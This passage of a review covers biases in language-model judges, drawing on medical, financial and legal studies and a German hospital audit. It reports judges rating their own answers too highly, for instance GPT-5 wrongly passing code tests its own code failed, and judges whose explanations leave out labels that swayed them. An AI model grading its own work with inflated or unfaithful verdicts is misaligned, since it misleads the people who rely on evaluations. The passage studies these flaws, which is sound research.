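The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far judges moved their own answers up. When a judge raises its own answer, it pushes the other models' answers down, which worsens the outside ranks used as their baselines. A comparison without this problem is possible because all eight models are both judges and candidates. If they all gave the same ranking, the ranks they gave their own answers would average 4.5, regardless of differences in quality. The actual average was 3.43, so judges moved their own answers up by about 1.07 positions.

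The rubric doesn't seem to cause the effect, because the average rank bias was +1.26 when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. Names don't explain it either. On 200 questions, labelling each answer with its model reduced the average from +1.24 to +1.15, so hiding names would not have helped. Rank bias varied much less between medical specialties, from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, than between judges.

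Ansari and colleagues repeated the experiment on 200 simulated consultations, in which each of the eight models played the clinician and a ninth, Mistral Small, played the patient. The average rank bias was about half as large as before, between +0.53 and +0.62, with no clear trend as the visible conversation grew from two turns to eight. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first overall at two turns and last at eight, and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. But at every length it ranked its own consultations higher than the other judges did. With this experiment and the smaller checks, the study covers 13,760 judgments.

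Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so it can't show whether the GPT judges overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which supplied the questions, the earlier GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers and agreed least with the specialists' ranking. That gives some reason to suspect that the GPT judges overrated their own answers here too. This matters for existing results because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks, as Ansari and colleagues point out. Each model wrote only one answer per question and judged it once, so the study doesn't measure how much its results would vary if it were repeated.

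### Visa's study of merchant risk

In finance, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models at Visa, the payments company, for *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. Two of the models gave their own work lower scores than the other models gave it, which seems to contradict the finding that every judge favours itself.

Payment networks give every merchant a category code, such as 5411 for grocery stores. Each model wrote one text describing five levels of merchant risk, with three example categories per level. The text had to cover business stability, regulation, fraud, returns and chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer disputes them). The models had a list of category names but no transaction data.

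The same five models then scored all five texts from 0 to 10 on accuracy, quality of the rationale, consistency, completeness and practical applicability. Each judge's score for a text was the average of ten scoring runs. In one condition the prompt named the model that wrote each text, and in the other it used the labels "Expert 1" to "Expert 5" instead. The researchers calculated own-score bias as a judge's score for its own text minus the average score the other four judges gave that text, which is the same calculation as Answer Score Bias.

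With names shown, the bias was −0.33 for GPT-5.1, −0.31 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, +0.21 for Perplexity Sonar, +0.71 for Grok 4 and +0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding the names reduced the size of these biases by 25.8% on average but didn't change the sign of any of them.

The ten runs may not have been independent, because the published prompt instructs the judge to carry out all ten and calculate the averages itself. In three of the 25 results with names shown, the final score differs from the average of its five criteria by up to 0.4 points. A difference of 0.4 is larger than the bias reported for three of the judges. The study also used only one text per model, so it can't show whether a judge would treat other texts by its own model the same way.

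Wang and colleagues then had 26 payment-industry experts score the texts with the same rubric, without knowing which model wrote which.

| Text by | Experts' average | Model's score for its own text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.08 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 8.80 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 9.34 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 9.08 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.52 | +0.79 |

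Across all 25 pairs of judge and text, the experts gave scores 0.46 points lower on average than the judges did. GPT-5.1 had seemed too harsh on itself only because the other judges were more generous than the experts. The scores Gemini and Grok gave themselves look even more inflated when compared with the experts' scores than with the other models' scores.

The last check used four years of payment-network data. The researchers gave each of the 39 categories mentioned in the texts a risk score based on fraud, chargebacks and returns, and compared these scores with the risk levels each model had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.77 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini, 0.61 for Grok and 0.56 for GPT-5.1. Perplexity's 0.49 was not statistically significant.

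This check tests the models as authors of risk assessments, not as judges. Models that scored themselves more modestly did not appear to do more accurate work. Gemini inflated its own score the most and had the second-highest correlation, while GPT-5.1 matched the experts' score and had the fourth-highest. But each model named only 15 categories, too few to rank the models reliably by these correlations.

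### Self-criticism or general strictness

The medical and financial results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that scores all answers harshly can still rank its own first if it scores them less harshly than the rest. GPT-5.6 Terra did this on the clinicians' questions. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Judge A in the invented example behaves the same way.

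Visa's measure can't separate harshness towards all texts from self-criticism. It leaves the judge's own score out of the average, which keeps the judge from influencing its own baseline, but a judge that takes half a point off every text will still appear to criticise itself by half a point.

The published scores can be corrected for how strictly each judge scores in general. GPT-5.1 scored its own text 0.335 points below the other judges' average, but it also scored the other four texts 0.219 points below that average. Only the difference, −0.335 + 0.219 ≈ −0.12, is specific to its own text. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying the same correction to every judge, and then of converting the scores to ranks and calculating Answer Rank Bias, using the results with names shown.

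| Judge | Own-score bias, names shown | Own-score bias, names hidden | After removing general strictness | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.12 | +0.25 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.50 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +0.57 | +1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.63 | +1.50 |

About two thirds of GPT-5.1's apparent self-criticism and most of Claude's disappear, while the self-preference of Gemini and Grok remains. No judge ranked its own text lower than the other judges did. Claude could not have shown a positive rank bias, because all five judges ranked its text first.

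GPT-5.1 may still score its own text somewhat more harshly than others. Compared with the experts, it scored its own text 0.01 points lower and the other four texts 0.34 points higher on average. Part of that gap arises because its scores covered a narrower range than the experts', which raises the scores of weak texts more than those of strong ones.

Score bias matters most where a fixed cutoff decides which texts pass, and rank bias where a hospital or bank is choosing between products.

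### Yes-or-no criteria don't remove self-preference

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges favour their own model's answers when grading with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Such a rubric might be expected to prevent self-preference because it leaves less room for taste than an overall ranking. They tested 12 judges on three benchmarks, IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. A program can check every criterion in the first two, since IFEval has instructions such as "no commas" and LiveCodeBench has tests that computer code must pass.

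The measure is based on how often a judge passes an answer on a criterion it actually fails. It divides this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Because both rates come from the same judge, its general leniency largely cancels out.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, or 38%. For code from unrelated models it wrongly passed 1.9%, a ratio of about 20. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures. The results on IFEval were much weaker, with 11 of the 12 ratios above 1 but only two clearly so.

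HealthBench has no program to settle whether an answer met a criterion, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. Six judges showed significant self-preference, with ratios above 1, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 1.54. Four judges, including both Llama models, had ratios significantly below 1. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, which can be enough to change the order of closely matched models.

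These estimates may be too low for some judges, because the five models whose votes set the reference came from the same families as the judges. When Pombal and colleagues left a judge's own family out of the vote, the ratio for gpt-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The judges also favoured themselves more on some medical subjects, including emergency referrals. A model that fails to advise a patient to go to hospital may overlook the same mistake when it judges the answer.

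On IFEval, presenting the criteria one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than presenting them all together. Pairwise comparison produced considerably more than either, so a rubric can reduce self-preference without removing it.

### Possible causes

A judge might favour its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging, rather than because it prefers its own text. Krumdick and colleagues' financial experiment showed that judges do badly on questions they can't answer themselves. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the self-preference in earlier studies this could explain. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original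 choice didn't depend on having written the answer.

When judging answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own inferior answers a 65.4% chance, 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge assessed another model's answer. The remaining 10% was concentrated in certain models and tasks.

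This finding weakens many earlier claims, but it doesn't weaken the newer results as much. Pombal and colleagues already compare a judge's errors on its own work with its errors on other models' work. Ansari and colleagues instead hold the answer fixed, so the rank bias they report could include mistakes that a judge shares with its own answer. They didn't test whether each judge would be equally generous to another model that made the same mistake.

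Judges may also favour their own model's answers because the style is familiar. Models differ in how they organise an answer, how much they hedge and which evidence they cite, and a judge may treat the habits it learned in training as signs of quality. This would explain why self-preference survives when models' names are hidden. Familiarity can be measured by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted even among the most predictable texts on LiveCodeBench and, very slightly, on HealthBench, so predictability can't be the whole explanation. They also asked judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition might cause the preference, or the same stylistic features might cause both.

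An experiment that removed differences in writing style supports this account. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story constraints from a list of 200. The wording was fixed, so the selections did not reveal how each model writes. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. After the researchers adjusted for judge strictness and selection quality, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, self-preference was only 0.003 points.

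In that experiment, judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. On the clinicians' questions, by contrast, showing names had slightly reduced self-preference. The labels may explain the difference, because a model told that an answer came from "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not recognise that name as its own. Choosing story ideas also differs greatly from giving medical advice, so neither result necessarily holds in the other setting.

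Judges could also favour other models in their family, because developers often train related models on similar text or on one another's outputs. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly marked failures by the related model gpt-oss-120B as passes 1.37 times as often as failures by unrelated models. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. But that average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours the other model in its family. If judges do favour related models, choosing a different model from the same developer would not make the judge independent.

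### Preferences that every judge shares

Measures that compare a judge with other judges can show only how that judge differs from the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that the biases in their measure sum to zero across the judges for any one text. So if all five judges overrate a text by one point, each judge's measured bias is zero.

The judges' average leniency of 0.46 points became apparent only when the experts scored the texts. Answer Rank Bias also cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. If all eight medical judges liked confident answers and ranked them equally high, the measure would show no bias, even if those answers were unsafe. It would also miss a shared preference for model-written over human-written text, particularly when models wrote all the candidate answers.

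Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence that judges share errors by looking at criteria that every candidate had failed. The correct verdict was always "fail", so the judges could agree beyond chance only by wrongly passing the same failures. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures this agreement, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench for five judges from different model families. These values are modest, but independent errors would have put them near zero, and a majority vote can leave shared errors uncorrected.

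The same difficulty affects attempts to find answers of equal quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's answer only with answers that received nearly the same score from two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that consistently picks its own answer from such pairs may be biased, but it may also be detecting a difference that both scoring models missed. To check the pairs, three experts grouped 1,000 answers, most of them close calls, by quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. This reasonably supports the method for general questions, but medical or legal answers would need their own check, because two answers that a language model scores equally may differ in a dose or a filing deadline.

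## Experiments on order, length and prompt wording, and the decisions they change

Self-preference is one way a verdict can depend on something other than the quality of the text. To find others, researchers change only a detail that shouldn't matter and count how many verdicts change. In an audit at University Hospital Essen in Germany, swapping the order of two discharge summaries reversed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

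### How the test works

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is a set of automated tests for judges. Like the experiment by Chen and colleagues on scientific claims, it combines harmless edits, such as added blank lines or a paraphrase, with edits that should change the verdict.

To test order, researchers show the judge each pair twice, with the texts swapped. Let F be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first text both times, and L the share on which it picks the last text both times. If the judge never declares a tie:

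Flip rate = F + L

Position bias = (share of all verdicts that go to the first text) − 0.5 = (F − L) / 2

Suppose two judges each flip on 30% of pairs when the order is swapped. One picks the first text both times on 28% of pairs and the second on 2%, so its position bias is 0.13. The other splits its flips evenly between the two positions, so its position bias is zero even though its verdicts on 30% of pairs depend on the order. Position bias matters most to a vendor whose product always appears second, while the flip rate matters to anyone who relies on single verdicts.

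### The Essen audit

Pakull and colleagues ran the most complete set of these tests in medicine. They used texts that clinicians at the hospital had already rated.

| Texts | Format | Number | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, 7 criteria | 105 | 3 or 4 clinicians |
| Summaries of nursing records | Pointwise, 10 criteria | 97 | At least 4 |
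| Discharge summaries, one human-written and one model-written | Pairwise, 5 criteria | 35 pairs | 4 clinicians |
| Letters explaining a tumour board's advice to patients | Pass-or-fail | 710 segments | 2 oncologists |

The six judges were open models with 24 to 235 billion parameters, which a hospital can run on its own computers. European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside servers, so Pakull and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT and Claude. They tried four set-ups. The simplest prompt gave the judge only the rubric's criteria. A second added rules from the codebook used to train the human raters, and a third added example judgments. The fourth was a jury of three judges that decided by majority vote.

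### Order and authorship

MedGemma 27B, a Google model with extra medical training, had the highest flip rate, at 34%. It agreed with the clinicians' majority on 54% of comparisons when the human-written summary came first and on 30% when it came second. Since the clinicians usually preferred the human-written summary, the drop means MedGemma tended to pick whichever summary it read first. Order affected the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b the least (50% and 48%). MedGemma had this problem despite its medical training, but testing one medical model isn't enough to tell whether the training, the model's size or something else caused it.

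All six judges must also have picked the model-written summary far more often than the clinicians did, because none was right more than 54% of the time in either order. The clinicians' consensus favoured the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, the model-written one in 7.4% and neither in 8.0%, so always picking the human-written summary would have been right in about 92% of the comparisons that had a winner.

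Pakull and colleagues also base this finding on the direction of the flips, which is weaker evidence. When the order of the summaries changed, MedGemma switched to the model-written summary in 32% of comparisons and to the human-written one in only 2%. But a judge that switches has chosen each summary once, so its switches show a preference for a position. Any preference for model-written or human-written summaries shows in the verdicts that stay the same.

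One of the judges, Qwen3-235B Instruct, had generated the model-written summaries, but judges from other companies also favored them, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. Pakull and colleagues suspect that judges reward surface features typical of model-written text. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues also found that verdicts in French medical question answering varied with the source of the answer.

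Some of the gap in Essen could come from the clinicians' own bias towards a familiar style. The clinicians agreed almost perfectly (AC1 of 0.931) on one of the five criteria, "human-written", so they could evidently tell which summary a colleague had written. In the Rwandan study *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any of the judges favoured answers from its own model family.

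Order matters much less to some stronger judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on general English questions. Position bias was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, which means that GPT-5.4 gave about 58% of its verdicts to one of the two positions. The small Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, at 0.192. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median flip rate was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may differ in normal use.

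Easy tests can make a judge look less biased than it is. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same title by Liu and colleagues) showed five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no position bias, but a judge can declare a tie when the answers are identical. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a position bias of 0.125 when Norman and colleagues gave it real pairs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges comparing the safety of two answers stuck with the first position in 14.3% of comparisons and with the second in 1.9%.

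### Length

Length is harder to test than order, because a longer answer may deserve its higher score, for example by including a warning that a shorter one leaves out. In the experiment on clinicians' questions by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places among the eight answers and 0.59 points on the five-point rubric. These figures compare answers to the same question assessed by the same judge, and they adjust for the answer's position and the model that wrote it. The judges included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the association hasn't disappeared in recent models.

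*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas et al., 2026) compared 71 human experts with six models and found that the models gave longer answers higher scores, while the experts did not. To separate length from content, the researchers then paired answers with unrelated questions, so that a question about a broken wrist might get an answer about asthma. Long answers kept their high scores, but short answers did not. A mismatched answer could still earn some points for clarity or grammar, but that doesn't explain why only the long answers kept their scores. The researchers also altered the judges' internal activity directly, a technique called steering, and concluded that verbosity was a major cause of the judges' preference for their own answers.

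In the Rwandan study, the effect of answer length on scores differed widely between judges. An answer one standard deviation longer had an estimated 1.20 times the odds of a higher score from both the clinicians and GPT-5, 1.11 times from MedGemma, 2.57 times from Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 times from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an answer of average length has a 50% chance of reaching a certain score, the longer answer has a 55% chance with the clinicians and a 77% chance with Gemini. On the criterion for irrelevant content, where padding should lower the score, every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient.

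The prompt in that study included an instruction not to let length affect scores, but such instructions seem to do little. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found that telling GPT-4 to ignore length left its length bias almost unchanged. The bias halved when GPT-4 first checked which points of the sample solution a student's answer contained and then counted them, because a student who repeats a point gets credit for it only once.

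Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 in all 21 judges, and they recommend that evaluators stop treating length bias as a leading concern in standard pairwise comparisons. Soumik's results for some of the same models conflict with this finding. The two answers in each of Soumik's pairs had the same substance, but one was about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge would declare a tie. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer by 12 points.

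Soumik's test measures length bias better, because the answers Norman and colleagues used differ in quality as well as length, and differences in quality can hide a preference for length. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which pads an answer by repeating its sentences. The padded version is strictly worse, so a judge that prefers it must be rewarding length.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. Four of the five preferred an answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose, by 40 to 76 points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while these four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A clinic that uses such a judge to compare a model's bulleted advice with a physician's plain letter could easily mistake this preference for a difference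 in quality.

### Labels, opinions and false authority

Some experiments leave the text alone and change what the judge is told about it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) added labels to pairs of answers to everyday questions. When the labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the dates swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source produced a shift of 18 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sensitive to dates, with a shift of 16 points. Both judges cited qualities such as clarity in their explanations and never mentioned the labels, so a reviewer reading the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

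Using such information is sometimes reasonable. A judge that can't verify a drug dose has good reason to mark down advice from 1950, and a lawyer would want to know whether an answer was written before a statute changed. Failing to mention the label is harder to defend. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then has to score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing the notes. This made the judges' rankings and explanations much less sensitive to labels.

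In finance, *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested how an opinion inside a document influences a model's judgement of it. The researchers gave 18 models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked whether each model was bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report opens with the analyst's rating, which the researchers kept, removed or replaced with a false one. GPT-5.1 gave the same rating as the analyst for 94.6% of reports when the rating was left in and 87.4% when it was removed. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement fell from 90.6% to 79.5%. Models also moved towards the false ratings, even though the rest of the report contradicted them.

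Following the analysts didn't help the models predict share prices. When the models could see the analyst's rating, their own ratings matched the shares' later performance about 33% of the time, roughly as often as the analysts' ratings did. Always answering "neutral" would have matched 40% of the time. The models were rating investments rather than texts, but a judge scoring an investment memo also reads its author's confident opening line and might be swayed in the same way.

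The closest legal experiment, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), also tests models that answer questions. It altered the authoritative material accompanying legal and medical questions and found that the changes could mislead the models. It also found that models often did better on legal multiple-choice questions when they saw only the answer options, which suggests that they relied more on the form of the options than on legal reasoning. Neither result shows how a model judge would treat a brief that confidently cites an overruled case. To find out, lawyers would need to plant such citations in otherwise sound answers and count how often the judge's score falls.

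### Prompt wording

In Essen, a written rule for each criterion raised every judge's average error in pointwise scoring, by as much as 0.25 points on the five-point scale. Examples were more useful, though not in every format.

| Format and measure | Effect of written rules | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average error | Worse for all six judges | Better for most judges |
| Pairwise, accuracy | Between −7.0 and +9.6 points | Better for all six, by up to 14.2 points |
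| Pass-or-fail, recall | Better for four judges by 7.5 to 10.2 points, worse for MedGemma by 9.8 | Between −14.8 and +16.7 points |

No prompt improved results in all three formats for any judge. Pakull and colleagues suggest that examples refine a judge's existing idea of "succinct", while rules replace it with an unfamiliar definition, though they did not test this.

Another medical study found the opposite. *Artificial Authority* reports that researchers refined a GPT-4o judge on 94 sets of medical questions and answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error fell from 1.20 with the first prompt to 0.94 with examples and 0.62 with written guidelines. The researchers developed these guidelines specifically for the judge, while the Essen rules came from a codebook for training people. That or the choice of judge may explain why the results differ. A hospital can't assume that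 either method will help without trying it on its own texts.

Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter a judge's verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge ten pairs of answers using two equivalent prompts, and ran each prompt 20 times per pair on each model. The majority verdict changed with the wording in five of the 20 combinations of model and question (25%).

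### Repeated runs and juries

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a number called the seed determines those random choices. Across three seeds, the Essen judges disagreed with themselves 6.5% to 10.3% of the time on whether a letter segment contained an error. On this task, gpt-oss-120b was the most consistent judge and Qwen3-235B Instruct the least, although Qwen was among the most consistent in the other two formats. Giving gpt-oss-120b examples reduced its average error in pointwise scoring but made its scores vary more between runs. Some of the flips in the order test are probably random too, but randomness alone wouldn't favour the first position.

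Yagubyan ran the same comparison 50 times for each of 29 pairs of answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from their pair's majority verdict. About a third of pairs never produced a different verdict, while 28% did in more than a fifth of runs. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so many of these changes were between two good answers. It took 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority verdict with 95% probability. Setting the model to its least random mode reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

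Repeating a judgment reduces only random errors. If a judge gives the right verdict on a pair 80% of the time, the majority of 11 independent runs is right about 99% of the time, but if bias makes the judge wrong 80% of the time, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge between runs, with a reliability of 0.992, but also had the largest position bias. In the Rwandan study, the average kappa between runs of the same judge was 0.90, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistently more lenient than the clinicians and GPT-5 consistently harsher.

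The Essen jury of gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B Instruct and Mistral's Magistral Small brought no clear gain either. The jury's accuracy was 44% when the human-written discharge summary came first, the same as the worst single judge's. All three members favoured model-written text, so voting couldn't remove that bias. Pakull and colleagues tested only this one jury and note that weighted votes or debates between members might do better.

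### What changes when a judge replaces the experts

Pakull and colleagues measured the effect on decisions by comparing the expert panel's verdicts with those of a judge and prompt that had matched the experts well in each format.

| Format | Judge and prompt | What changed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | gpt-oss-120b with examples | The rating category | 57.2% | 48.5% to 64.8% |
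| Pairwise | gpt-oss-120b with examples | The winner | 41.7% | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Pass-or-fail | Qwen3-235B Instruct with rules | A major or critical error passed unnoticed | About 10% of such errors | 5% to 18% |

These judges were selected using the same expert ratings that were then used to evaluate them, so their results on new texts would probably be somewhat worse.

The judge's ratings differed from the clinicians' in consistent directions. On report summaries, it overrated succinctness by 1.31 points on average and accuracy by 0.66, but underrated thoroughness by 0.48. It also underrated thoroughness on nursing summaries, by 1.05. A developer who followed these scores would make the summaries longer, although the clinicians already found them less succinct than the judge did. Overrating accuracy is more dangerous because it hides errors. No single correction would fix every criterion,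 since the judge overrated usefulness on report summaries and underrated it on nursing summaries.

Replacing the panel with a single clinician would also change many ratings. The human benchmark for average error was 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 on nursing summaries. All the judges did worse than the benchmark on report summaries, but most were statistically indistinguishable from it on nursing summaries. A change from four to five on one criterion may not affect which product a hospital buys.

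Both the judge and the clinicians preferred human-written discharge summaries overall, so a hospital that only wanted to know whether the model wrote better summaries than its physicians would have reached the same answer from either. But the judge's margin was much narrower. It preferred the human-written summary in 66.3% of comparisons, while the clinicians favored it by 84.6% to 7.4%. On clinical utility, the judge changed the winner in 54.3% of pairs.

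In pointwise scoring, the judges' ratings diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. This is worrying because clinicians are likely to trust a judge most on cases that seem clear, but part of the result comes from the measure used, Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of ratings and, on its usual scale, runs from 0 when they are distributed identically to 1 when they don't overlap. If every expert gives a text 5 and the judge gives it 4, the divergence is 1. If half the experts give it 4 and half give it 5, the judge's 4 produces a divergence of only 0.31. On average, the judges' scores were slightly closer to the experts' median when the experts agreed more. In pairwise comparison, divergence was high where the experts were split, because the judges rarely declared a tie.

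The audit covers one hospital, and its samples are small, especially the 35 pairs of discharge summaries. It tested each format on different texts, so the poor pairwise results could come from the format or from the difficulty of discharge summaries. Some of the larger judges also ran in compressed versions, which may have affected their scores.

The largest gap is the lack of closed frontier models. Norman and colleagues' results suggest that some of them would reverse their verdicts less often when the order changed, but they still might not be good substitutes for clinicians. In the Rwandan study, even the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to run the same kind of substitution test to find out.

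### Why good agreement coefficients hid the problem

The judges' overall AC2 on report summaries was between 0.62 and 0.87. AC2 can be this high even for a judge that changes more than half of the rating categories, because near misses get partial credit. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a score that is one point off gets 15/16 of full credit. Suppose clinicians rate half of a set of summaries 3 and the other half 4, and a judge rates each one a point higher. The judge's category is wrong every time, but its AC2 is 0.85, which counts as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

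In error detection, the problem is easy to miss because serious errors are rare, as they were in the invented patient letters. The next table compares two judges on 1,000 segments. Their recall figures are the highest and lowest from the audit, and the numbers of false alarms are invented.

| | Sensitive judge | Lax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors flagged | 90 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Other segments flagged | 300 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
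| Agreement with the experts | 69.0% | 90.4% |
| AC1 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

Qwen3-235B Instruct with written rules had the highest recall and the lowest AC1 in the audit. Its low threshold for flagging text largely explains both why it caught so many errors and why it raised so many false alarms. Adding the rules raised its recall by about 10 points. The version of the model that reasons before answering was more often right when it flagged a segment, but with the same rules it caught only 62% of the serious errors.

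Some of the false alarms may have been real errors. The reference counted only errors that at least one oncologist had graded as major or critical, so a judge that correctly flagged a minor error would have been marked wrong. Reading a sample of the flagged segments would show how many contained minor errors and whether a clinician would have wanted to see them.

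## Audits that change the patient, borrower or litigant described

A judge can agree well with experts overall and still be stricter about texts that concern certain people. A counterfactual audit tests for this by changing only one fact about the person in a case, such as race, sex, age, income or language, and comparing the model's verdicts on the two versions.

The method can test whether a judge scores an AI-written answer differently because of the patient it concerns. It can also test a model that assesses people directly, for example by deciding how urgently a patient needs care or whether to approve a loan. Almost all published experiments are of this second kind. A model that treats borrowers unfairly may still judge texts about them fairly, so these results are only indirect evidence about judges.

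### Average differences and flipped verdicts

Suppose a judge passes or fails 100 AI-written answers to patients' questions. It sees each answer twice, and only the patient's sex changes.

| | Woman: pass | Woman: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man: pass | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Man: fail | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Let w and m be the verdicts on an answer when the patient is a woman and a man, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For n answers:

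Mean difference = Σ(w − m) / n = (12 − 12) / 100 = 0

Flip rate = (number of verdicts that change) / n = (12 + 12) / 100 = 24%

The pass rate is 62% for both sexes, so an audit that compared only averages would find no bias. But the 12 answers that fail only for women might all be about chest pain. The judge would then be stricter on answers about chest pain when the patient is a woman, and this would not show in the average because the judge would be more lenient for women on other subjects.

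Some flips may be random. If the judge also changes 24% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt again, the flips are not evidence of sex bias. This rate for identical prompts, called the noise floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models acting as clinical agents in work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, which Young and Matthews (2026) cite in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reduces the problem by asking each question five times before and after the change and counting a flip only if the majority answer shifts.

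### Few tests of judges themselves

Li and colleagues credit only one of the 49 medical studies they reviewed, MedHELM, with assessing demographic bias. But Bedi and colleagues, who created MedHELM, did not test whether their jury's scores change when the patient described changes. One of MedHELM's benchmarks, RaceBias, tests whether models can recognize racially biased content in medical answers. A model could do this well and still score a sound answer lower when the patient is Black.

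No published experiment seems to have had a judge rescore the same AI answer with only the patient's race, sex, age or income changed. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) comes close, but it varies the age, gender and ethnicity of the answer's supposed author.

*FairLens* (2026) used a judge to check answers from eight vision-language models, which take both images and text, for bias. On legal questions, the judge flagged 15.2% of answers about older people and 11.7% of answers about young people. On healthcare questions, it flagged 8.8% and 5.5%. The models may have written more biased answers about older people, or the judge may have been more likely to flag an answer because it was about an older person. To tell which, researchers would have to give the judge the same answer with only the person's age changed.

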